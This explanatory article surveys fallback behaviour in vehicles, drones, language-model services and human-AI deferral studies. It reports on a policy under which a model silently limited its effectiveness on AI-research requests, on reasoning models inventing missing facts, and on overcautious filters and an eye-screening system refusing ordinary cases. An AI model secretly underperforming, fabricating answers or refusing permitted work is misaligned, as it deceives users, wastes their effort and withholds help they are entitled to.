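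The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, because most of the calculation is done in advance. The robot stayed within its limit when Jäger and colleagues deliberately introduced faults. The guarantee depends on knowing the robot's position and the bends ahead for the whole recovery. It also assumes simplified motion, so the researchers used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the robot has to predict. A delivery drone would need the same kind of proof for wind and for its landing places, which is much harder than proving that a slow robot can return to a line on the pavement.

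### Returning to normal

Switching back too early can make a vehicle alternate rapidly between controllers, and this switching can make the vehicle unstable. Musau and colleagues' car returns to its main controller only after that controller has proposed safe commands for 30 periods in a row, or 1.5 seconds.

A fixed waiting time can be far too long. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a robot had to stay with its safety controller for 12.45 seconds after each switch, even if it had recovered sooner. Jäger and colleagues replace the fixed wait with a test of the robot's position and heading. The main controller takes over only once the robot is well inside a small region around its path where stability is mathematically guaranteed, so a small wobble at the region's edge doesn't cause another switch.

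These tests show that the vehicle is back under control, but not that its inputs are normal again. A car that has slowed down in fog may be stable while its camera images are still useless. The system should therefore also wait until the detector has stopped flagging. If it must receive 30 unflagged inputs in a row, at 20 inputs a second, the wait would be 1.5 seconds without false alarms, but would average 3.7 seconds with independent false alarms at a rate of 5 per cent. A rule that tolerates an occasional flag would avoid much of this delay.

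AESOP resumes normal operation as soon as the language model classifies an anomaly as harmless. If the language model selects a fallback, the drone commits to it. This makes sense for landing, because repeatedly switching plans close to the ground could be more dangerous than completing an unnecessary landing.

### What road and aviation rules require

UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers cars that keep themselves in lane without constant supervision. When such a car reaches the limits of its approved conditions, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It slows down, normally in its lane, and switches on its hazard lights. Its braking should not exceed 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

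Under the regulation, the automated system is thus expected to keep driving after it requests help. An amendment in force since 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at the target rate, so its perception has to remain good enough while it travels more than half a kilometre. If unusable camera images prompted the request, the car needs another source of information for that distance.

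Under EU Regulation 2019/947, a drone's remote pilot must discontinue a flight when continuing it may endanger other aircraft, people or property. For riskier flights, operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, in which they plan a contingency volume around the intended flight area. If the drone enters that volume, it follows a prepared procedure, such as returning or landing at a chosen site. If it leaves that volume too, emergency procedures apply, which may mean ending the flight at once. A further buffer on the ground covers the area where the drone might come down.

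The method requires operators to plan these responses, including where to land, before take-off. But its boundaries are mainly positions in the air, and a drone can receive an image unlike anything in its training data while flying within them. The operator therefore needs a separate rule for when the vision system flags an input.

### When the fallback causes the harm

Stopping can create its own problems, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Many traffic lights went out, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic at junctions. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The power cut caused a sudden rise in these requests, and the delayed answers added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

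Each car's caution was reasonable by itself, but problems arose because many cars requested help at once. This is likely whenever one event makes inputs unusual across a whole city. If ten operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, they can answer 20 a minute. When 100 cars request help at once, the last one gets its answer after five minutes. A company that plans its staffing around the average number of requests will have too few operators during such an event. It needs either spare capacity or a fallback that gets a car out of the junction without an operator's help.

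Moving out of the way can be just as dangerous. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres as it tried to pull over. According to Cruise's recall report, the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and so directed the car out of the traffic lane. The car should have stayed still, although pulling over is sensible after many collisions. The software chose its fallback using the same mistaken interpretation of the scene that made a fallback necessary, so a separate sensor that could detect a person under the car would have been more useful than a better plan for reaching the kerb.

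## Language models and the services built on them

Unlike a moving car, a service built on a language model can wait while it asks the user a question. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. The service can check the request before the first pass, the text as it grows, or the finished answer.

A service built on a language model receives three kinds of improper input. A question may have no answer or may omit a fact needed to answer it. A request may be outside the application's purpose, as when someone asks a bank's assistant for a recipe. Or a request may trigger a safety filter, a separate classifier used to detect content the provider doesn't want to supply.

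Unanswerable questions and off-purpose requests resemble out-of-distribution (OOD) input, because the developers didn't build or test the system to deal with them. But a request that a safety filter flags may closely resemble the training data. A model trained on a lot of text about malware may be good at writing it, which is why the provider wants to block the request. A detector that measures distance from the training data would let that request through, so safety filters look for particular subjects. Their false alarms mostly affect people with honest reasons to work on those subjects.

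### Questions with no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. In one example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog whose prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram. A 10-kilogram dog would get 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog 150, so a good reply is to ask what the dog weighs.

The dataset covers six situations in which a model should refrain from answering: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false statement, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal views, the background lacks a necessary detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

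Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the maths and science questions by taking problems from standard tests and deleting everything before the final question. For instance, "Anna has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left?" would become "How many are left?" They also kept the complete versions, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything.

A response counted as abstaining if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty, pointed out what was missing or answered only part of the question. A small language model classified every response. It was right on 88 per cent of a sample that people had also labelled, so small differences between models don't mean much.

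Models abstained on nearly all the unanswerable questions in one set of known unknowns, but on almost none in a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights did about equally well, so a larger model does not solve the problem, just as a larger classifier did not solve it for look-alike photographs. Models were usually right when they abstained, so their main fault was missing unanswerable questions. Most could probably have abstained more often without raising too many false alarms.

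Reasoning models, which learn to write out a long series of steps before they answer, were worse at abstaining. In a comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, two reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they came from. More reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally reduced abstention further. Some models expressed doubt while reasoning, then made up the missing fact and gave a definite answer.

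The training method may explain this. In a series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention fell at the stage that rewards answers a program can check. If every training problem has a right answer, the model is sometimes rewarded for guessing but never for saying "I don't know".

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions an application sends with each request) made models abstain more often, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. It is still the easiest measure for a developer to try. The models in the study are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer can check by deleting facts from the application's own questions and seeing whether the model still answers.

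### Longer answers when a premise is missing

A reasoning model may do much more computation on an improper input than on a proper one, whereas an image network does the same amount whatever the image shows. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as many tokens when a question lacked a necessary fact as when it was complete. The extra text didn't help them identify the missing fact. Models without reasoning training wrote shorter replies and quickly noticed what was missing.

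The reasoning models often detected the improper input early too, but they didn't act on it. They went back over the question, proposed possible meanings and questioned each one.

If 5 per cent of a service's questions lack a premise and each takes two to four times the usual number of tokens, those questions use between 10 and 17 per cent of the tokens the service generates. Stopping early on them would therefore save more than 5 per cent of the tokens.

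*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly, and it proposes a method that makes them abstain more often. If the signal is already there, a service could look for it during the reasoning, stop the run and ask the user for the missing fact instead of returning a wrong answer. If the signal became clear 300 tokens into what would have been a 3,000-token response, stopping there would avoid 90% of the generation.

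A false alarm is also less disruptive than in an image network, because the user only has to answer one unnecessary question. But reasoning models may express passing doubts even about solvable problems. A service that stopped at the first doubtful sentence could ask for clarification constantly, so its developers would have to set the threshold for stopping using both complete and incomplete questions.

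### Requests outside the application's purpose

An off-purpose request differs from an unanswerable question because the model can often answer it well. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* gives the example of a music application whose developer doesn't want playlists of heavy metal. The developer sets up a guardrail, AWS's name for a configurable filter, by naming and defining the topic and adding a sample request. The developer also writes the message that users will see.

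When a user asks for two heavy metal songs, the guardrail blocks the request and returns an apology that the application can't answer questions about heavy metal. The application receives the stop code `guardrail_intervened` and, if the developer has turned on tracing, the name of the forbidden topic. In AWS's sample, the model processes no tokens, and the check takes 240 of the call's 721 milliseconds. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the customer pays for the check but not for the model.

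A list of forbidden topics covers only what the developer thought of, so the music application would still answer a question about income tax. Rozumnyi and colleagues found the same problem in image classifiers, which rejected unfamiliar objects far more reliably once someone had named those objects. If an application has a narrow purpose, it may be easier to describe the requests it should accept and decline the rest, though the check could then reject an unusual but proper request.

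Developers can measure a guardrail's false alarms before letting it block requests. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, in which the guardrail evaluates requests but blocks nothing. The developer can run this mode on ordinary traffic, see what the guardrail would have blocked and adjust the settings.

### What an application receives after a safety flag

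A provider can respond to a safety flag by refusing before any text appears, stopping partway through the answer, delivering the text with annotations, or passing the request to another model. The table draws on Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, Microsoft's *Content streaming* and the AWS guides.

| Response | What the application receives | Text already shown | Who pays |
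|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses before any output | `stop_reason: "refusal"` and usually a category | None | Customer, in three of five categories |
| Anthropic stops mid-stream | The same code | Application must discard it | Customer, for the input and the text sent |
| Anthropic passes a streamed request on | A `fallback` block naming both models | Stays, and the second model continues it | Customer, for the second model and sometimes the refusal |
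| OpenAI blocks a cybersecurity request | A `cyber_policy` error, sometimes mid-stream | Application must handle it | Not specified |
| Microsoft blocks the prompt | HTTP error 400 | None | Customer, for evaluating the prompt |
| Microsoft stops the answer | `finish_reason: "content_filter"` | Application must remove it | Customer, for the prompt and the text generated |
| AWS blocks the request | `stopReason: "guardrail_intervened"` | None | Customer, for the check only |

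Most of these codes reach only the application, so the user learns of the flag only if the application displays something. AWS replies with a message written by the developer. Anthropic leaves the wording to the application. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* told developers that a refusal contained no message and that they had to write one. The current API adds a category, such as `cyber` or `bio`, and a readable explanation.

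Anthropic advises developers to display this explanation but not to write code that depends on its wording, which varies. AWS's sample of a Claude refusal shows a different sentence for the same category.

### Refusing before the answer starts

Anthropic returns a refusal as a normal response with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, so error counts don't include it. A developer who watches only the error rate could think the service is working properly while a tenth of its users get empty replies. In a batch of requests processed together, a refused request is also marked "succeeded". Anthropic recommends recording each refusal as a separate event.

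The model can also refuse in its own words, without any filter. Anthropic explains that such a refusal arrives as ordinary text, so the application can't recognise it by its stop code. To count every withheld answer, the application has to check the text as well as the stop code.

Anthropic charges for a refusal that comes before any output if it falls in the categories for biology, the development of competing AI models or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It doesn't charge for such refusals in the categories for cybersecurity and general harms. Anthropic's stated reasons are that the charge disrupts large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards and that the billed categories had few false positives as of September 2026. An honest user still pays for those few false positives. All refusals count against the customer's rate limit, whether or not they are billed.

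An application normally sends the whole conversation with each new message, so the filter rechecks a refused message every time. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase that message, or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals continue. Resending the request to the same model usually results in another refusal.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* notes that the filters examine files, search results and saved memories as well as what the user types. A user who sees a refusal after a harmless question may not know that a document caused it, and a category name won't help much. A notice that identified the document would let the user remove it and continue.

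OpenAI sometimes holds back a reply while it runs further checks. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the reply begins streaming if it passes, and the user sees no text if it fails. OpenAI suggests that applications show a loading symbol during the wait. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about such a check in the company's own products doesn't by itself mean that the user broke a rule.

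Repeated flags can change how OpenAI treats a whole account. According to a June 2026 OpenAI help page, many risky requests could lead to extra checks on everything the account sent, whatever the subject. OpenAI also warns developers that an organisation that repeatedly exceeds its risk thresholds may lose access to the model, usually after seven days. Developers can reduce this risk by attaching a stable identifier to each end user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole application. But OpenAI can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a mistaken block affects a user far more than losing one answer would.

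### One stream through a filter that runs alongside

Microsoft offers a filter that checks text while the model is still writing it. The company has published a sample of the filter's messages, from an exchange in which a user asks for the lyrics of a Beatles song.

1. The service checks the prompt and reports it as safe for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence.
2. It sends the answer a token at a time, with no verdict attached.
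3. It sends a message without new text, which reports characters 65 to 1,056 as safe in the same four categories.
4. It sends a second message about the same characters. The filter for protected material has found copyrighted text, and the finish reason is `content_filter`.
5. The stream ends.

The character positions start at the beginning of the prompt, and the answer seems to begin at about character 65. By the time the filter flags the text, the application may have shown 991 characters, nearly the whole answer. The text stays on the screen unless the application removes it.

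An application that treated the verdict in the third step as clearance would approve text that the service blocks in the next message. Microsoft's messages also include a `check_offset` field, which gives the position up to which every check has finished. It stays at 65 in both messages, so the service never cleared any of the answer. While the stream is running, an application should rely on that field rather than on the first favourable verdict.

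Microsoft guarantees the warning within a window of about 1,000 characters from the offending text. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and a token averages four characters, those 1,000 characters take 5 seconds. In that time, a person reading 240 words a minute would read about 20 of the roughly 170 words, so removing the text as soon as the warning arrives would hide most of it from the reader. Removal would not help if a program had already read the answer aloud, emailed it or run it as code.

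AWS has a similar mode, described in *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, in which the service sends text immediately, checks it in the background and blocks later text once it finds a problem. This mode can't mask personal details such as names, presumably because masking has to happen before the text is sent.

### Holding text back until the check is done

By default, both companies hold text in a buffer, check it and release it in pieces. The user never sees unchecked text, but has to wait for the first piece. For agents built on AWS's platform, *StreamingConfigurations* sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters.

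The table assumes the same 200 characters a second, and that each check takes 240 milliseconds, as in AWS's heavy metal example.

| Filter | Added wait before the first text | Unchecked text the user may see |
|---|---|---|
| Runs alongside the model | None | About 1,000 characters |
| Holds 50 characters at a time | 0.5 seconds | None |
| Holds 1,000 characters at a time | 5.2 seconds | None |

The buffer size has little effect on when a 1,000-character answer finishes. With either size, the last text appears 0.24 seconds after the model writes it, provided the checks keep up. With 50-character pieces they barely keep up, because the model writes each piece in 0.25 seconds. A model twice as fast would write these pieces faster than the filter could check them, unless several checks ran at once.

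Small pieces also give a filter little context. A filter that checked only 50 characters at a time might pass a harmful instruction spread over several sentences or block a harmless phrase that the next sentence explains. It can avoid this by processing the earlier text again with each new piece, but that takes more computation.

For most applications, the half-second wait seems a minor drawback. Microsoft recommends the buffered filter for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the faster one for uses such as internal development tools, where the application can remove text after showing it. Voice assistants are a difficult case because they must reply quickly but can't take back what they have already said aloud.

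### Returning the text with annotations

A filter can also mark doubtful text and leave it in place. Microsoft's *Content filter annotations* describes this for groundedness, a check of whether the source material supports the answer. In annotate mode, the application receives the whole answer and the position of the unsupported part (characters 27 to 127 in the sample). In filter mode, the service blocks the text. The customer presumably pays for an annotated answer as usual, since it is delivered in full.

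The annotation has one field for whether the filter detected a problem and another for whether it blocked the text. When the filter detects a problem in annotate mode, the first field is true and the second is false. An application that reads only the second field will treat an unsupported answer as a good one.

AWS warns that its guardrails return the same code, `guardrail_intervened`, when they block a request and when they only replace a name or an email address with a placeholder and deliver the rest of the answer. Software that discards every response with that code will throw away usable answers. The trace shows which of the two happened, but it also contains the original name or email address. A developer who saves traces in an ordinary log would store the details that the guardrail removed.

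### Passing the request to another model

A service can also hand a flagged request to a less capable model, which limits the harm the answer could help cause. A security engineer with an honest question may still get a good answer from that model. The Simplex design for vehicles also uses a fallback, but it relies on its safety controller because engineers have verified it.

Anthropic's API sends a refused request to a second model only if the developer asks for it. The developer can let Anthropic choose that model based on the flag's category, or name up to three models to try in order. Only a safety refusal triggers the switch. The API returns server errors and rate-limit errors to the application unchanged.

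When the filter flags a streamed answer partway through, the text already on the screen stays and the second model continues from it. If the application isn't streaming, the API drops the partial answer and the second model starts again from the beginning. The same request can produce quite different answers in the two modes. In both, the customer pays each model's rate for the text it wrote, including any text the API dropped. A credit covers the cost of loading the conversation into the second model's cache.

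The response names the model that wrote it, and a `fallback` block marks the point of the switch. For about an hour afterwards, the API may send later messages in the conversation straight to the second model, which avoids paying for another likely refusal. Those replies contain no `fallback` block, because no model refused. An application that relied on the block would tell its users about only the first switched reply. To label every reply correctly, it has to read the model's name each time.

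The second model also needs spare capacity. If it has reached its rate limit, the application gets the original refusal and, at best, a suggestion of a model to try. A sudden rise in flags could therefore use up that capacity when the most users need it, much as the power cut in San Francisco overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

In Anthropic's own applications, switching to a second model is on by default. According to Anthropic, the application shows a notice that the model has changed and labels the answer. The conversation then stays with the second model until the user switches back. If the user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. Pausing suits users who are comparing models or need consistent results, because an answer from the wrong model may be worse for them than no answer.

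### Disputes over rerouting without notice

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered that OpenAI was sending some of their messages to a different model. The Decoder reported that OpenAI made the switch without notifying users when a conversation became emotional or sensitive. Many of those who objected were paying for access to a particular model, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

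Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied that the routing was a test of a system meant to handle such conversations with extra care (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The routing applied to single messages, and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. This is weak disclosure because users have to suspect a switch before they know to ask, and someone in distress who notices a sudden change of tone is unlikely to suspect one.

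A second dispute, in February 2026, concerned Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. In the Hacker News thread *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*, a user posted a log in which GPT-5.2 had answered a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that automated monitors looked for suspicious cybersecurity activity and sent risky traffic to GPT-5.2. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors could flag legitimate work.

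Anyone who read the request logs could see the information from the start, but notices in the product came later, at first only in a test version of the command-line program. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted a plan to add them everywhere, with a link to a programme through which users could regain access by verifying their identity. The Hacker News thread includes a complaint that rerouting returned even after verification, though one complaint can't show how common this was.

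By June 2026, OpenAI was telling users when an extra check was running and offering them a faster, less capable model. It promised not to use that control to switch models silently. A shorter July version of OpenAI's page omits both the option and the promise, but the omission doesn't show that silent switching resumed.

The most serious of the three disputes involved Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card, a document describing its tests and safeguards, that Fable would identify requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit its effectiveness on them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Fable would do this without notifying the user, and that the policy caused an outcry.

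Rerouting gives the user an honest attempt by a weaker model, whereas under this policy the model the user chose could deliberately give a worse answer. A researcher might then abandon a sound idea because the code for it failed, or publish a comparison in which Fable did badly for reasons nobody could see.

Anthropic defended the restriction itself, telling Fortune (2026) that enforcing it avoided helping the people most willing to break the company's terms. But honest users can't report a false alarm they don't know about, so a hidden safeguard also keeps the provider from getting the complaints it needs to correct its filter.

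Anthropic reversed the policy within days, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and apologised. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers. Under the new rule, flagged requests visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, as requests about cybersecurity and biology already did (quoted in WinBuzzer, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction. The category remains in the API as `frontier_llm`, and by September Anthropic counted it among the categories with few false positives and charged for refusals under it.

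## How people respond to warnings and withheld answers

When a service withholds an answer and defers to a person, the outcome depends on how well that person decides. Designers usually estimate the combined accuracy from old records, using the model's accuracy on the cases it would keep and people's accuracy, measured when they worked alone, on the cases it would pass to them. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 cases and gets 95 per cent right, and doctors working without a model were right on 80 per cent of the other 100. The estimated accuracy of the team is 93.5 per cent.

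This estimate assumes that a doctor who reads "the model is unsure" decides just as well as one who never had a model. If the message lowers the doctors' accuracy to 70 per cent, the team's accuracy falls by only one point, to 92.5 per cent, but all the extra errors affect patients about whom the model was unsure.

### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A doctor who would have noticed pneumonia without help may miss it after a program wrongly rates it unlikely, because the rating gives the doctor less reason to keep looking. People can also make the opposite mistake and distrust a good system after seeing it fail.

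People's opinions of a system are a poor guide to whether they will follow it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI system, although people had written all of it. Wrong advice still made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

Withholding a doubtful answer should prevent automation bias, whereas a tag works only if the warning outweighs the answer's influence.

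### Four messages about wildlife pictures

Bondi and colleagues compared these options on pictures from camera traps, which take a photograph when something moves nearby. In the Serengeti collection they used, about seven pictures in ten are empty because heat or wind triggered the camera. Their model scores how likely each picture is to contain an animal, and defers to a person when the score falls between two thresholds. They set the thresholds to defer about 1 per cent of pictures. They estimate that this would cut the time people spend checking a typical month's pictures from 302 hours to at most 3.

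They recruited 198 people online and asked each to judge whether 80 deferred pictures contained an animal. Each person saw 20 pictures with each of four messages:

- no information about the model,
- the deferral status alone ("AI model deferred"),
- the prediction alone ("AI model predicts no animal present"),
- both together.

The researchers used four random assignments of pictures to messages, so that no one message would get all the easy pictures. The table shows the share of correct answers; guessing would give 50 per cent. The two approximate figures follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report.

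| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral status hidden | 58.4% | about 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Deferral status shown | 61.9% | about 59% | 60.4% |
| Average | 60.2% | 57.8% | |

People did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it had predicted. Bondi and colleagues think people took the message as a sign that the picture would be difficult, and so concentrated harder. They suggest that future experiments record how long people take, which would help test this.

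Showing people both messages closely resembles tagging the output, because they see the prediction and a warning about it. Their accuracy was about 59 per cent, hardly better than with no message, so the warning roughly made up for the harm the prediction did. For a single yes-or-no decision like this one, the result favours withholding the doubtful answer and telling the person so.

### Why wrong predictions had more influence

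Showing people only the model's prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 points on pictures the model had classified correctly, but lowered it by 8.7 points on pictures the model had misclassified. Their accuracy on the misclassified pictures fell to 41.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

Wrong predictions changed more answers than correct ones because more people disagreed with them to begin with, not because they were more persuasive. People and the model tended to find the same pictures difficult. Without seeing any prediction, people agreed with the model on 69.6 per cent of the pictures it got right, but on only 44.9 per cent of those it got wrong. A correct prediction could therefore change at most 30.4 per cent of answers, and a wrong one at most 55.1 per cent. Dividing the changes in accuracy by these shares suggests that, in both cases, about one in six people who disagreed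 with the model switched to its answer.

Seeing a prediction also raised people's agreement with the model more when they were unsure, by 11.6 points where they had little confidence in their own answers and by 4.5 points where they had more. Deferred cases are often hard for people too, so a doubtful prediction appears when people are most likely to follow it.

The size of the harm depends on how Bondi and colleagues chose the pictures. They balanced correct and incorrect predictions, so the model alone scored 50 per cent. It scored 57.7 per cent on all the pictures it deferred in the test collection. At that score, if the gains and losses per picture stayed the same, showing people the prediction would lower their accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 in the experiment. On the same assumption, showing it would help if the model were right on more than 63 per cent of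 deferred pictures.

The practice session may also have increased the harm, because it gave participants reason to expect a much better model than they got in the main test. The model was right on nine of the ten practice pictures, and nobody told participants that it had deferred on every picture in the main test.

The choice of message makes little difference to the wildlife project's overall accuracy. The model deferred 1,297 of about 150,000 test pictures, so with a gain of 3.5 percentage points on those, about 45 more pictures would be labelled correctly and overall accuracy would rise by 0.03 percentage points. In a hospital, 45 wrong decisions would matter much more. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would hold for other data, other uses or more expert users. They also gave the test to two experts on the Serengeti pictures. Both did better when they knew the deferral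 status, although the effects of the messages combined somewhat differently for each.

The experiment also lacks a group that never had a model. Even when participants judged a picture without a message, they had practised with the model and saw its messages on other pictures.

### Clinicians and withheld diagnoses

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, did measure people's performance before they had a model. They gave 259 clinicians in nine US states written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have any combination of them. Each cause has its own standard treatment, so for every case the clinicians decided separately whether to give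 antibiotics, diuretics and steroids.

Each clinician first treated three patients without a model, then six with one. The model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. Three of these six cases included at least one prediction that the researchers had identified as potentially harmful. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the potentially harmful predictions and still saw the other scores.

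The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so that they could study how clinicians respond to a withheld prediction without also testing a detector. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions for their 45 patients. To imitate a detector's false alarms, they included some correct predictions, about a tenth of the 28. The table covers only treatment decisions for these 28.

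| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The percentages in the second row are out of the decisions where the patient didn't need the treatment, and those in the third row are out of the decisions where the patient needed it.

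The fall from 62 to 50 per cent is automation bias. Withholding the predictions raised accuracy to 55 per cent, which was not statistically significantly different from 62 per cent. But the improvement came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments. Clinicians missed as many needed treatments when the model deferred as when it gave them wrong predictions. With deferral, they missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they had without a model, a statistically significant increase. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure.

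So a clinician who reads that the model has deferred decides differently from one who never had a model, at least in this task. The size of the difference is less certain. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for missed treatments are wide, at 22 to 42 per cent without a model and 31 to 53 per cent with predictions withheld. The cases without a model also always came first, so tiredness or hurry towards the end of the roughly 20-minute survey could explain some of the increase, which was nearly the same in both groups.

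Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed treatments. One is that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. To prevent this, the survey required them to select the statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" before continuing, but they may not have kept it in mind. The other is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, the clinician may treat the heart failure and think less about pneumonia.

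Clinicians also rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred, with an average rating of 1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without a model. Bondi and colleagues thought that expecting a difficult picture made people more careful, but any extra care didn't prevent the additional missed treatments.

The effects may depend on experience and training. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their work, missed treatments rose by 13 points when the model deferred, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training, and by 10 points among physicians. These comparisons are exploratory because the study was too small to test them. The clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more likely to be male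 and to be physicians, and any of these differences could explain their smaller increase in missed treatments.

The survey used written cases, which leave out much of hospital practice. A clinician treating a real patient may feel more pressure to be right, which could change how much they rely on the model. They can also order another test or examine the patient again as treatment continues, and the survey can't show whether this follow-up would catch the missed treatments.

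### One withheld answer or several

Each wildlife picture required one decision, so when the model withheld its prediction, the person got only a reason to look carefully. The clinicians had three decisions to make and could often see predictions for some of them. Jabbour and colleagues therefore argue that results from a single yes-or-no decision don't transfer directly to a task with several.

This explanation fits both results, but the studies differ in other ways. Bondi and colleagues tested members of the public on pictures, and their comparison group had already practised with the model. Jabbour and colleagues tested professionals on medical records, and their comparison group hadn't yet seen a model. An experiment that withheld either one prediction or all three for the same patients would be a much better test.

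Such an experiment would also help designers decide how much to hide. Withholding every prediction for a patient whenever one is doubtful would leave no visible score to distract from the hidden one, but it would also discard good predictions. The 28 withheld predictions concerned 23 patients, for whom the model made 69 predictions, so hiding everything would have removed another 41, most of which were right.

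A designer who keeps the good predictions could word the message to remind clinicians that the condition is still possible, for example "Pneumonia not assessed. It may still be present." Nobody has shown that this works. Requiring an entry for each condition is probably not enough, because the survey already asked clinicians to estimate the likelihood of all three causes before choosing treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest formal training in what a deferral means. Until a hospital has tested its own design, it should measure missed and unneeded treatments separately, because one can rise even when overall accuracy doesn't fall.

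### An eye-screening system that refused poor pictures

A withheld answer can also cause trouble for the people who handle the case next. Google found this in Thailand between 2018 and 2020, when it tested a system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. Google's system could in principle give one in under ten minutes.

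Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that the picture quality the system required conflicted with what clinics could achieve. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, developers had trained the system on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poorer ones. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the pictures.

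At first, patients whose pictures were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, particularly when they saw no sign of disease in the rejected picture and thought the trip unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. Each new attempt also meant waiting 60 to 90 seconds for the picture to upload over a slow internet connection, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

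The developers saw rejecting an unclear picture as the cautious choice, because it avoided falsely reassuring a patient. But Thailand has so few specialists that unnecessary referrals take appointments from patients who need them. If the country met its official target of screening 60 per cent of its diabetic patients in a year, and referred a fifth of those screened because of poor pictures, each of its 200 specialists would receive about 2,700 extra patients.

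*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed rejected pictures together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The system still withheld its answer, but patients travelled only if necessary. This is a better default wherever a person can judge the input remotely.

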